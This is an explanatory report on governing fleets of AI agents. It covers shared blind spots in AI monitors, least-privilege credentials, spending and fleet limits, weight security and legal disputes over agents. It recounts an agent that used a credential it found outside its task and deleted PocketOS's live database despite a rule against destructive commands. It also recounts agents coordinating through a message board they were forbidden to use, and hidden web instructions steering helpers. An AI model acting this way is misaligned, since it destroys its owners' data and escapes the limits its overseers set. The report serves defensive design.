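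Logs are more useful than alarms for finding kinds of failure that a company had never considered, because the company can search its records afterwards, as OpenAI did after the intrusions. This helps it warn the victims and prevent a repetition, but does not undo the first failure.

Constraints are more reliable than monitoring against failures that people can foresee. If a monitor misses an agent's attempt to delete a database, the data may be lost, unless the agent has no permission to delete it. Constraints also reduce the work of monitoring, because an agent that can no longer make payments can move to a lower tier, where it no longer produces alerts that people have to read.

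### Monitors that share the agents' faults

In auto mode, one Claude model checks the work of another. If both learned that old backup files are usually clutter, the agent may delete the only copy of something important and the monitor may approve the deletion.

Suppose the monitor shares the agent's misjudgement in a fraction *s* of bad actions and always misses those. If it misses a fraction *m* of the others, its total miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. A company might add more monitors of the same kind. If *k* of them make their other mistakes independently, the miss rate is

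*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>.

This cannot fall below *s*, as the table shows for monitors that each miss 5 per cent of the actions outside the shared blind spot.

| Bad actions in the shared blind spot | Missed by one monitor | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 10.2 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
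| 50 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 50.1 per cent | 50.0 per cent |

The size of the blind spot is hard to measure because testers can only plant faults they have thought of, and outsiders may think of others. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks for two weeks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent on a collection that included attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement was not limited to known examples. However, the 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary use.

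Another outside test was less informative about the monitor. Trajectory Labs tried to take control of agents through instructions hidden in the material they read, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were very few for the monitor to stop.

Using a monitor from another company should reduce the faults that the monitor and the agent share. It would also remove a conflict of interest, because a company that sells agents has a commercial reason not to interrupt them too often. But AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so some faults may be common to all the models. The customer would also have to let a second company read its agents' transcripts.

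A developer can make a monitor somewhat more independent by giving it different information. Auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a bad action is justified. Anthropic found that the monitor did worse on real overreaches when it also received the explanations and the results of the tool calls. The Constitutional Classifiers similarly combine a probe with a larger classifier, because each caught things the other missed.

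A company also cannot assume that a monitor that works today will work as well on its next model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI adds in its letter that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

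The best protection against a shared blind spot is evidence that does not depend on an AI model's judgement, such as network records, file backups or a bank statement. An accountant who compares the agents' payments with the bank's records will notice that $50,000 went to an unknown supplier, even if the agent and three monitors all classified the invoice as genuine. However, it may be too late to recover the money by then.

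## Access controls on agents, customers and staff

An access control is a rule about who can reach what, enforced by software or a lock. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, the database software rejects the command. This works whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed an instruction hidden in a web page or intended harm, and it doesn't require anyone to be watching.

Access control combines authentication, which establishes who is asking, with authorisation, which establishes what they may do. A hotel, for example, checks a guest's passport to confirm who they are, then issues a card that opens only their room and only until checkout. For agents, the usual aim is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

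Permissions limit what an agent can reach but don't control how well it uses that access. An agent with permission to email customers can still send them false information, and preventing that requires rules about what the emails can contain.

### One request, step by step

Take again the agent that investigates a slow website. An employee called Maria has given it the task, and it wants to read the server's logs. A well-designed system handles the request in five steps:

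1. **Identity.** When the agent starts, it receives a name and a secret cryptographic key that belong to this running copy alone. It signs its requests with the key, so other programs can verify the name.
2. **Delegation.** Maria logs in and confirms that the agent may work for her. The system links the agent to her account, but the agent never receives her password.
3. **Permission.** An authorisation server issues a credential that allows the agent to read the web server's logs for the next 30 minutes. Engineers call this an access token, which has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.
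4. **Check.** The log server verifies that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers reading these logs. If the agent asks to delete them, the server refuses.
5. **Record.** The server notes which agent read which file, when and for whom. The agent cannot edit this record.

A NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists existing standards that could support these steps. SPIFFE gives identities to running programs. OAuth issues limited credentials, and people already use it when they let an app see their calendar without giving it their password.

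Many users give an agent their own login, a practice that NIST's *Back to the Future* describes as having quickly become common. The agent can then reach everything the user can, and if it deletes a file, the log shows that the user did it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the practice at a conference in October. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

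Credentials should expire because they leak. An ordinary credential works for anyone who holds it, and NIST notes that people often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the intruder decrypted stored customer variables, the settings in which customers often keep passwords and keys, in up to 1.85 per cent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed six and a half hours after the first break-in. A credential stolen at the start would have stopped working long before then if it had been set to expire after 30 minutes, although an intruder who was still inside might have stolen its replacement.

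A standard called DPoP also ties the credential to the agent's secret key. A thief who copies only the credential cannot use it, because they cannot sign requests without the key. DPoP does not help if the attacker takes over the agent itself.

Nobody could choose permissions one at a time at a site the size of Stargate Abilene. Giving each run its own credential would mean issuing about 42,000 a second, based on the 3.6 billion runs a day calculated earlier. Computers can issue them from templates, such as "read web logs for 30 minutes". Staff might then have only a few hundred templates to review, but a mistake in one would affect every agent that used it.

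### Passing work to other agents

Maria's agent might start several helpers, for example one to read the logs, one to try changes on a test copy and one to search the web for similar faults. Each should receive only part of what the first agent may do. If the first agent has the permissions *P*<sub>0</sub> and a helper's task needs *N*<sub>1</sub>, the helper should get at most

*P*<sub>1</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *N*<sub>1</sub>,

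which means the permissions that are in both sets. If that helper starts another, it can pass on at most *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *N*<sub>2</sub>. Permissions can therefore shrink along the chain but never grow. A helper's credential should also expire no later than the one it came from.

An agent should give its helpers fewer permissions than it has, because each helper is another place where something can go wrong. For example, a helper that searches the web reads pages written by strangers, and one of them may contain a hidden instruction to restart the company's server. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obeying such an instruction, the chance of a restart is about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) when all of them can restart the server, and 0.1 per cent when only one can.

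A helper may still get around its limits by asking a more powerful agent to act for it. The web searcher cannot restart the server, but it can tell the first agent that a restart is necessary. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission tricks a program that has it. One remedy is to attach a history to each request, so that the server can refuse a restart that began with the web searcher. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry such information from agent to agent. This works less well when the first agent reads the searcher's report and then requests the restart itself, since the request appears to have begun with the first agent. The company cannot simply forbid that, because the helpers are only useful if the first agent acts on what they find.

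The record also has to show the whole chain of authority. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank proposes that every grant of authority state who gave it, who acts, for whom, what it permits and whether the holder may pass it on.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with booking and payment software. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date, and the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

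The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential there did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

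The next day, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. News reports such as Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* repeated the claim that this answer was a confession. The answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The incident is better evidence that written instructions can fail to restrain an agent, since this one had been told not to run destructive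 commands unless the user asked for them and ran one anyway.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower credential. Crane wrote that every Railway credential was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could limit a credential to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's credential had the widest scope. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

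Both may be partly right. These narrower credentials limit where the holder can act, but PocketOS needed a limit on what the holder could do. Its domains probably belonged to the live system, so a credential restricted to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. A credential that allowed only domain changes would have prevented it.

| Control | Likely effect in the PocketOS case |
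|---|---|
| Credential only for changing domains | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Credential only for staging | Railway refuses the deletion, but PocketOS cannot use the credential for live domains |
| Credential that expires after an hour | The agent probably finds it too late to use |
| Agent confined to the files for its task | The agent does not find the credential |
| Separate identity for the agent | The agent can still use the credential it found |
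| 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS can undo the deletion |

Railway's website already had the 48-hour delay, and the company has since extended it to commands from programs. The delay limits the action itself, so it works even when the permissions are wrong.

Confining the agent to its own files would have protected PocketOS against every stray credential outside them. In practice, an agent has the permissions its owner gave it plus those of any credential it can find. NIST warns that a strictly limited agent may use forgotten credentials or security flaws to gain more access. A company that adopts least privilege for new agents therefore also has to find and cancel its old credentials.

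### Combined permissions and lost usefulness

Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. If the two can exchange messages, customer data can leave the company without either agent exceeding its permissions. Someone reviewing 20 permissions might need to consider 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

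Booth and colleagues raise a related problem. An agent may combine data from several sources into something more sensitive than any one of them, and it is unclear how to decide whether the user may see the result. A company can label sensitive data and block outgoing email from any agent that has received it, directly or through another agent. But the label spreads whenever a labelled agent messages another, so much of the fleet may eventually be unable to send email.

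Least privilege also conflicts with agents' ability to find solutions nobody planned, which is part of what makes them useful. Maria cannot list the files her agent will need before anyone knows why the website is slow. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for such tasks but do not answer the question.

An agent could start with few permissions and request more as it works. If a person approves each request, approval fatigue becomes a problem again. If software decides, someone has to write its rules. A reasonable compromise is to give agents broad access to test copies and strictly limit actions that nobody can undo. In the PocketOS case, these limits would hardly have hindered the agent, because it didn't need to delete live data to repair a staging environment. The compromise works less well in a hospital, where an agent can do serious harm just by reading the wrong patient's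 file and repeating its contents.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

A company that runs agents on its own systems can set up both the agents and the systems. NIST says existing standards already allow narrow, short-lived credentials. In September, it completed guidelines on protecting credentials from misuse (NIST, 2026). Access is harder to control when agents use another company's systems, because the two companies have to agree on how to identify the agents.

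Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September, saying that it did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta replied that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, but any program could copy that line. In October, Meta and Sierra published a draft protocol that would let a business verify an agent and tie the session to that agent, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026).

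There is more agreement on principles than on protocols. In October NIST published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises: each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access that its owner can withdraw, and a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and has not yet published its practical guide.

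NIST's earlier request for comments drew about 650 responses. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said more of them favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents and their users expect finer control than current identity systems provide. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is examining whether OAuth's assumptions still hold for agents. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the proposals under discussion are not yet accepted standards.

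Eichholtzer rates governments as strong at authenticating the person who approves an agent's action, but says the means of confirming that the action is within the agent's authority are still "to be built".

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an ID that others could use to look up information, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) also discusses binding an agent to the person or company legally responsible for it. A shop could use such IDs to decide whether to deal with an agent, and an investigator could use them to find its owner. But an ID by itself does not restrict an agent, and a criminal's agent might carry a stolen one or none. The scheme would therefore depend on banks, shops and websites turning away agents without a valid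 ID.

Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that IDs can also expose the people behind the agents. If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, websites can combine their records of what its user reads and buys. Agents could instead use a new ID for each task, with a trusted body keeping the list of owners, but anyone who stole that list could identify everyone on it.

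### Checks on who rents computing power

Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. These companies would keep records on their biggest customers and report high-risk ones to the government. Unlike a company that sells chips, a provider that rents them out can withdraw access at any time.

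In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule when Donald Trump returned to office a year later. Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty, but not the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. American export rules were written mainly for shipments of chips, so a foreign company may be able to rent chips that it could not buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such remote use.

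Rules designed for training can miss fleets of agents. The revoked order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for training a model. At 57.5 agents per GPU, the criminal imagined earlier with 1,200 agents would need only about 21 modern GPUs. If each GPU performed 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, together they would take about 60 years to reach the threshold. A threshold of 20 GPUs would cover the criminal, but also many universities and small companies. The criminal could still avoid it by renting seven GPUs from each of three providers, or by paying for access to a model instead of renting hardware.

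Customer checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Providers would have to store identity documents, and the break-in at Railway shows that a hosting company can lose control of what it stores. A journalist investigating a government may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone renting 10,000 GPUs would lose little extra privacy, since a provider is unlikely to sign such a large contract without knowing who the customer is. The case for checks is therefore strongest for very large customers, and much weaker for those renting only enough hardware for a thousand agents.

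### Access to model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring, permissions or customer checks. Developers of open models such as Kimi K2.6 publish their weights, so preventing copying matters only for models whose weights are private.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report recommends keeping the weights on a few well-protected systems and giving fewer people access to them.

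Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal a model. The chance that at least one is willing is 39 per cent among 500 employees with access, but 1 per cent among ten. If copying the model requires two people's approval, a thief needs an accomplice, and the chance that at least two of the ten are willing is about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume that employees' choices are independent, but a foreign intelligence service might recruit or threaten several of them.

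Electricians and cooling engineers can do their jobs without access to the model weights. An operator can encrypt the weights in storage so a technician who removes a drive cannot read them. Some chips can also protect the weights in memory while the model runs.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which slows theft because the weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take nearly six days to copy out, which gives staff time to notice. But a large site has to let much more data through. Abilene's agents are calculated to write about a gigabyte of text a second, and a thief who hid the same model's weights in 1 per cent of that text could copy them out in about 14 hours.

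Separate limits on the data leaving each rack would work better. The agents on one rack of 72 GPUs write about 0.17 megabytes a second, and copying the model out at that rate would take 35 days. To go faster, a thief would have to take over many racks at once. An operator would need to set the limit higher to allow for images and other large files, which would shorten the time.

An agent could also steal a model's weights. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published practices for organisations that train and test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies single out copying model weights and running a model unmonitored as ways an agent's activity could continue outside its operator's control. They advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit security mistakes, and recommend least privilege, single-use machines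 and a short list of permitted network connections.

Most agents that work for an AI developer do not need to read the weights, because they can send requests to a running model and receive text back, as a customer does. Agents that run training experiments may have to load and change the weights, so the developer has to give them that access and rely more on isolated machines and limits on outgoing data.

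## Limits on what agents may do in the human world

An agent with the right credentials can still overpay a supplier, sign a bad contract or call the same stranger forty times. Preventing this requires action limits, which are rules set in advance about what an agent may do freely, may do only with approval, or may never do.

### Free, approved and forbidden actions

A company whose agents buy its office supplies might sort their actions like this:

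| Class | Examples | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Comparing prices; ordering up to $500 of goods from a known supplier | Carries out the action and records it |
| With approval | Ordering from a new supplier; signing a contract for more than a month | Holds the action until a person decides |
| Forbidden | Changing a supplier's bank details; raising the agent's own spending limit | Refuses, even if the user asks for it |

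OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which predates most of today's agents, recommended restricting what agents can do and requiring approval for some actions, but it did not settle which ones.

The list of actions that need approval has to stay short, because people stop reading requests closely when they get too many. It also has to be worth the reviewers' time. Suppose a share *p* of some kind of action is bad, each bad one does harm worth *H*, reviewers catch a share *c* of the bad ones, and each review costs *R*. Approval then pays for itself only if

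*p* × *c* × *H* > *R*.

If one action in 10,000 is bad, a ten-minute review costs $10 and reviewers catch 90 per cent of bad actions, review is worth its cost only when a bad action would do more than about $111,000 of harm. If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, the threshold rises to about $735,000. For an order that can lose at most $5,000, even the better reviewers would save an average of only 45 cents per $10 review, so a cap on the price is cheaper than review.

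### Where to draw the lines

Reversibility is the most common criterion for limiting what agents may do. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email or make a stranger forget a patient's diagnosis. Whether an action is reversible often depends on the system around it. Some hosting services erase a deleted database immediately, while another waits 48 hours, so the deletion can be undone if somebody notices in that time. The number of actions matters too, because a shop can refund one customer who received the wrong goods, but refunding 100,000 might bankrupt it.

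Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to how bad it is. Deleting a rough draft may be permanent but trivial, while a passenger whose flight is cancelled may be able to rebook but still miss a funeral. The size of the possible harm is therefore a better guide in principle, but someone has to estimate it beforehand. Price is an easy proxy for the harm a purchase could do, but there is no equally simple proxy for a change to a hospital's software.

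An agent's effect on third parties matters because users can accept risks to their own files but not to other people's. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt imagines an agent that needs its user's Social Security number to apply for a credit card. The user is in a meeting, so the agent phones the user's mother, who also knows the number and tends to answer. The user gave the agent access to their contacts, but the mother never agreed to anything. However, nearly every email affects someone else, so requiring approval for every action that affects a third party would cover most of an office agent's work. A more practical test is whether the other person expects the contact and can easily refuse it.

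The remaining criterion is how long an agent works without supervision. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent that fails to find an old email. It changes its search program, which produces an error. It then installs a missing component, which causes a conflict, and may end up reinstalling the whole system. Each step looks reasonable given the one before. If an agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying on course at each step, it has a 96 per cent chance of doing so for 38 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance for 1,000.

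### Osogami's limit on autonomous operation

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), by the IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami, proposes this criterion out of concern about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Existing rules often treat how much computation went into training a model as a sign of danger. Osogami objects that agents gain much of their ability from the computation they do while planning, which is hard to measure because agents can store results, reuse them and share them with others.

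Osogami would regulate sequences of actions. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. In the simplest version of the proposal, an agent may take *T* actions in a row without consulting a human if there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk. It must consult a human if it needs to take more. The developer would send a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it.

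This scheme is attractive because applying it requires knowing only what the agent has done, not the state of the whole world. Osogami concedes that a sequence's length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including more dangerous ones.

The evidence is hard to obtain because a large fleet needs much stronger evidence than a small one, and some harms take months to appear. If three million sequences end without a catastrophe, a regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The number of agents calculated for Stargate Abilene would complete that many sequences in 72 seconds, but at a rate of one in a million they would also cause 3,600 catastrophes a day. Osogami intends the scheme to slow agents down, but if each extra step required a month of observation, raising the limit from 38 actions to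 1,000 would take 80 years, which may be slower than intended.

The result also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with a tangible effect outside the agent. Under this definition, the count for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run might be close to zero, despite the millions of messages between its agents. But one command can start a program that sends 10,000 emails, and counting the emails would be safer than counting the command.

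For several agents working together, Osogami would limit the size of the whole network of their actions. A central controller could count the actions, or the agents could report them to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that combine by chance. Osogami also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit. This is a weak point because PocketOS's agent ignored a written rule against destructive commands, and an agent might ignore its limit in the same way, so a separate program should count the actions.

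A step limit is more useful for triggering a check than for measuring danger. It would catch an agent that has drifted for hours, but not one that deletes a database with its first command.

### Authority budgets

A company can limit how much an agent may do in total instead of counting its steps. Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* defines an authority budget as the maximum power an agent can exercise before a human approves more. An agent that manages a telecoms network might be allowed to read measurements and recommend changes, but need approval to reroute traffic, reset passwords or spend money.

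A budget can limit anything software can count, such as dollars spent, emails sent, files deleted or chips rented. A budget for money should count everything the agent commits the company to spend, not only what leaves the account that day. A three-year subscription at $40 a month, for example, uses $1,440 of the budget. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract without anyone reviewing its terms. A few clauses, such as a promise to cover all of a supplier's losses, have no upper limit, so they can't fit within any budget and a person should approve them.

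When an agent passes work to helpers, their budgets have to come out of its own. Otherwise, an agent with $500 could give ten helpers $500 each, and the helpers could spend $5,000 in total. If it instead gives them $40 each, it has $100 left. Permissions don't have to be divided this way, because ten helpers can all have permission to read the same file.

### From one agent to the whole fleet

If a company has 10,000 agents and each may spend $500 without asking, together they can spend $5 million without breaking a rule. This could happen even if the agents didn't conspire, for example if a faulty update led all of them to conclude that the company needed more printers.

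The company also needs a fleet limit, which caps what all its agents do in total. Suppose that on an ordinary day 2 per cent of the agents buy something, for $200 on average, and together spend $40,000. A fleet limit of $60,000 would leave room for a busy day and reduce the worst possible loss from $5 million to $60,000.

To enforce the limit, every purchase has to pass through one shared account. The software must check the balance and deduct the money in a single step, before the payment goes out. Otherwise, if $500 is left and 1,000 agents check the balance at the same moment, each will see enough money for a $500 purchase, and together they will spend $500,000. In a very large fleet, one account might become a bottleneck. The company could split the $60,000 among 100 smaller accounts, but some agents would then run out while others had money to spare.

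Each agent needs its own spending limit as well as the fleet limit, because otherwise one faulty agent could use up the day's money and stop the other 9,999 from working. The fleet also needs limits over periods longer than a day, because a thief who takes $50,000 a day stays below the daily limit and collects over $18 million in a year.

Spending is easier to limit than other things agents do. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared message board that they were not supposed to use. Tsipursky points out that agents that pool credentials, tools and information have more power than any one agent's permissions suggest. A spending account would not have registered this coordination. A limit on the agents' combined outgoing connections might have, if it had covered the message board.

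### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

Stock trading became too fast for people to react to long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American broker, cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which triggered an old, defective function that could not tell when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), the software sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, if someone had taken five minutes to notice the fault and five more to stop it, the firm would still have lost about $100 million.

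Staff also had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders before they reach it. SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls for Brokers* (2014) explains what the checks must do:

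- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- run automatically whenever any part of the trade is electronic;
- remain under the broker's own control, so that a customer cannot adjust them.

A broker that uses several checking systems has to coordinate them, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Under the rule, the broker uses its own judgement to set the totals but must be able to justify them.

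The limit on a broker's total exposure is effectively a fleet limit. Knight had financial controls, but they could not block orders that exceeded the firm's total limit, and Knight had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. The rule alone was therefore not enough to limit Knight's exposure. In its own review, Knight had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, rather than asking what would happen if the trading software failed. It paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

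Companies can copy these checks for agents that make payments, rent chips or send bulk email. The comparison is weaker for other work. A computer can add up stock orders because each has a price and a quantity, but nobody has a similar unit for adding up the harm from a leaked medical record, a misleading email and a deleted photograph. Orders also reach an exchange through a limited number of brokers, while an agent with a web browser can act through millions of sites. An exchange can cancel some obviously mistaken trades afterwards, but actions elsewhere can rarely be undone. An agent might also look for a way around the controls, which Knight's defective software didn't do.

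### Dealing with people

People treat a request differently if they know it comes from a machine, so several laws require disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people online about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

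A disclosure rule is easy to add to an agent's software, such as a fixed sentence at the start of each call. It prevents one kind of deception, but answering the call still takes up a person's time. Bhatt reports that one user's agent telephoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Bhatt proposes that companies log every request their agents make to people and cap the number per hour.

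Limits on agents' phone calls need to apply to the total each person or business receives from all fleets. A cap on each agent wouldn't protect a popular restaurant, because 1,000 agents could each call it once, stay within a limit of one call an hour, and still leave the staff unable to serve their guests. Companies do not share the records needed to count these calls, but a public list of numbers that agents may not call would help and wouldn't require those records.

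Agents can also pay people to act for them in the physical world. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace, agents book people for tasks such as photographing a school building, putting up signs or reporting on a restaurant's food. This weakens any safety argument that relies on agents having no bodies. An agent can also divide a job among several people so that none of them understands the whole. To burgle a warehouse, for example, it might pay one person to photograph the gate, another to note when the guard leaves and a third to rent a van.

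Workers need protection, as the public does. Bhatt wants them to know that an AI agent is directing them, to receive a minimum rate of pay, and to be free to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade someone's privacy. A company could reasonably let its agents hire people for a list of routine errands and require approval for anything else. The agent should also have to state the purpose of each task, because a worker who knows it is more likely to notice that something is wrong. The stated purpose could be false, and nobody would know unless the marketplace compared related jobs.

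### Websites that refuse agents

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in a dispute over whether Amazon or Perplexity's users should decide which agents may use Amazon's shop. Perplexity's agent is part of its web browser, Comet, which runs on the user's computer. The agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms restrict agents to the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an agent.

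Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may enter online platforms for their users.

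The ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the Act concerns access by a person, and that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers directly and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user had accessed them, with the agent's help. The Act is mainly a criminal law, and courts must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary customers criminals.

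This was a narrow decision about a temporary ban. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether a company with more control over its agent could count as entering the site itself. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. It filed an amended complaint on 21 September, just after blocking Meta's agent Muse with a notice that referred customers to the conditions they had accepted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the latest ruling, a federal judge removed parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to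 proceed, as Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

Both companies make a reasonable comparison. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares its agent to an ordinary browser that fills in the customer's address. Amazon also has commercial reasons for its position, since it has launched its own agents and, as Perplexity points out, agents do not look at advertisements. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

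A company that runs agents can, without waiting for the courts, forbid them to look for another way in when a site has refused them. Such a rule might have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian Medicare site. But any large platform could then shut out competitors' agents by refusing them. The rule also works only if the agent can tell a refusal from an ordinary fault, and many error messages don't make the difference clear.

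### Property and legal personality

The law treats companies as persons, so they can own property, make contracts and go to court, but AI agents generally can't. An agent can still control property in practice. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend the money in it, and the network doesn't check whether the key's holder is human.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the idea did not become law. It appeals because accident victims could sue the robot itself without having to show which programmer or owner was at fault. But an agent has money only if somebody gives it some, so a company could deploy a risky agent with only $1,000, leaving its victims to share that sum. It is also unclear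 whether, if an agent in debt starts 10,000 copies of itself, each copy owes the money.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow a program to control a company. A person could set up a limited liability company whose founding agreement binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every company to have a human member or director.

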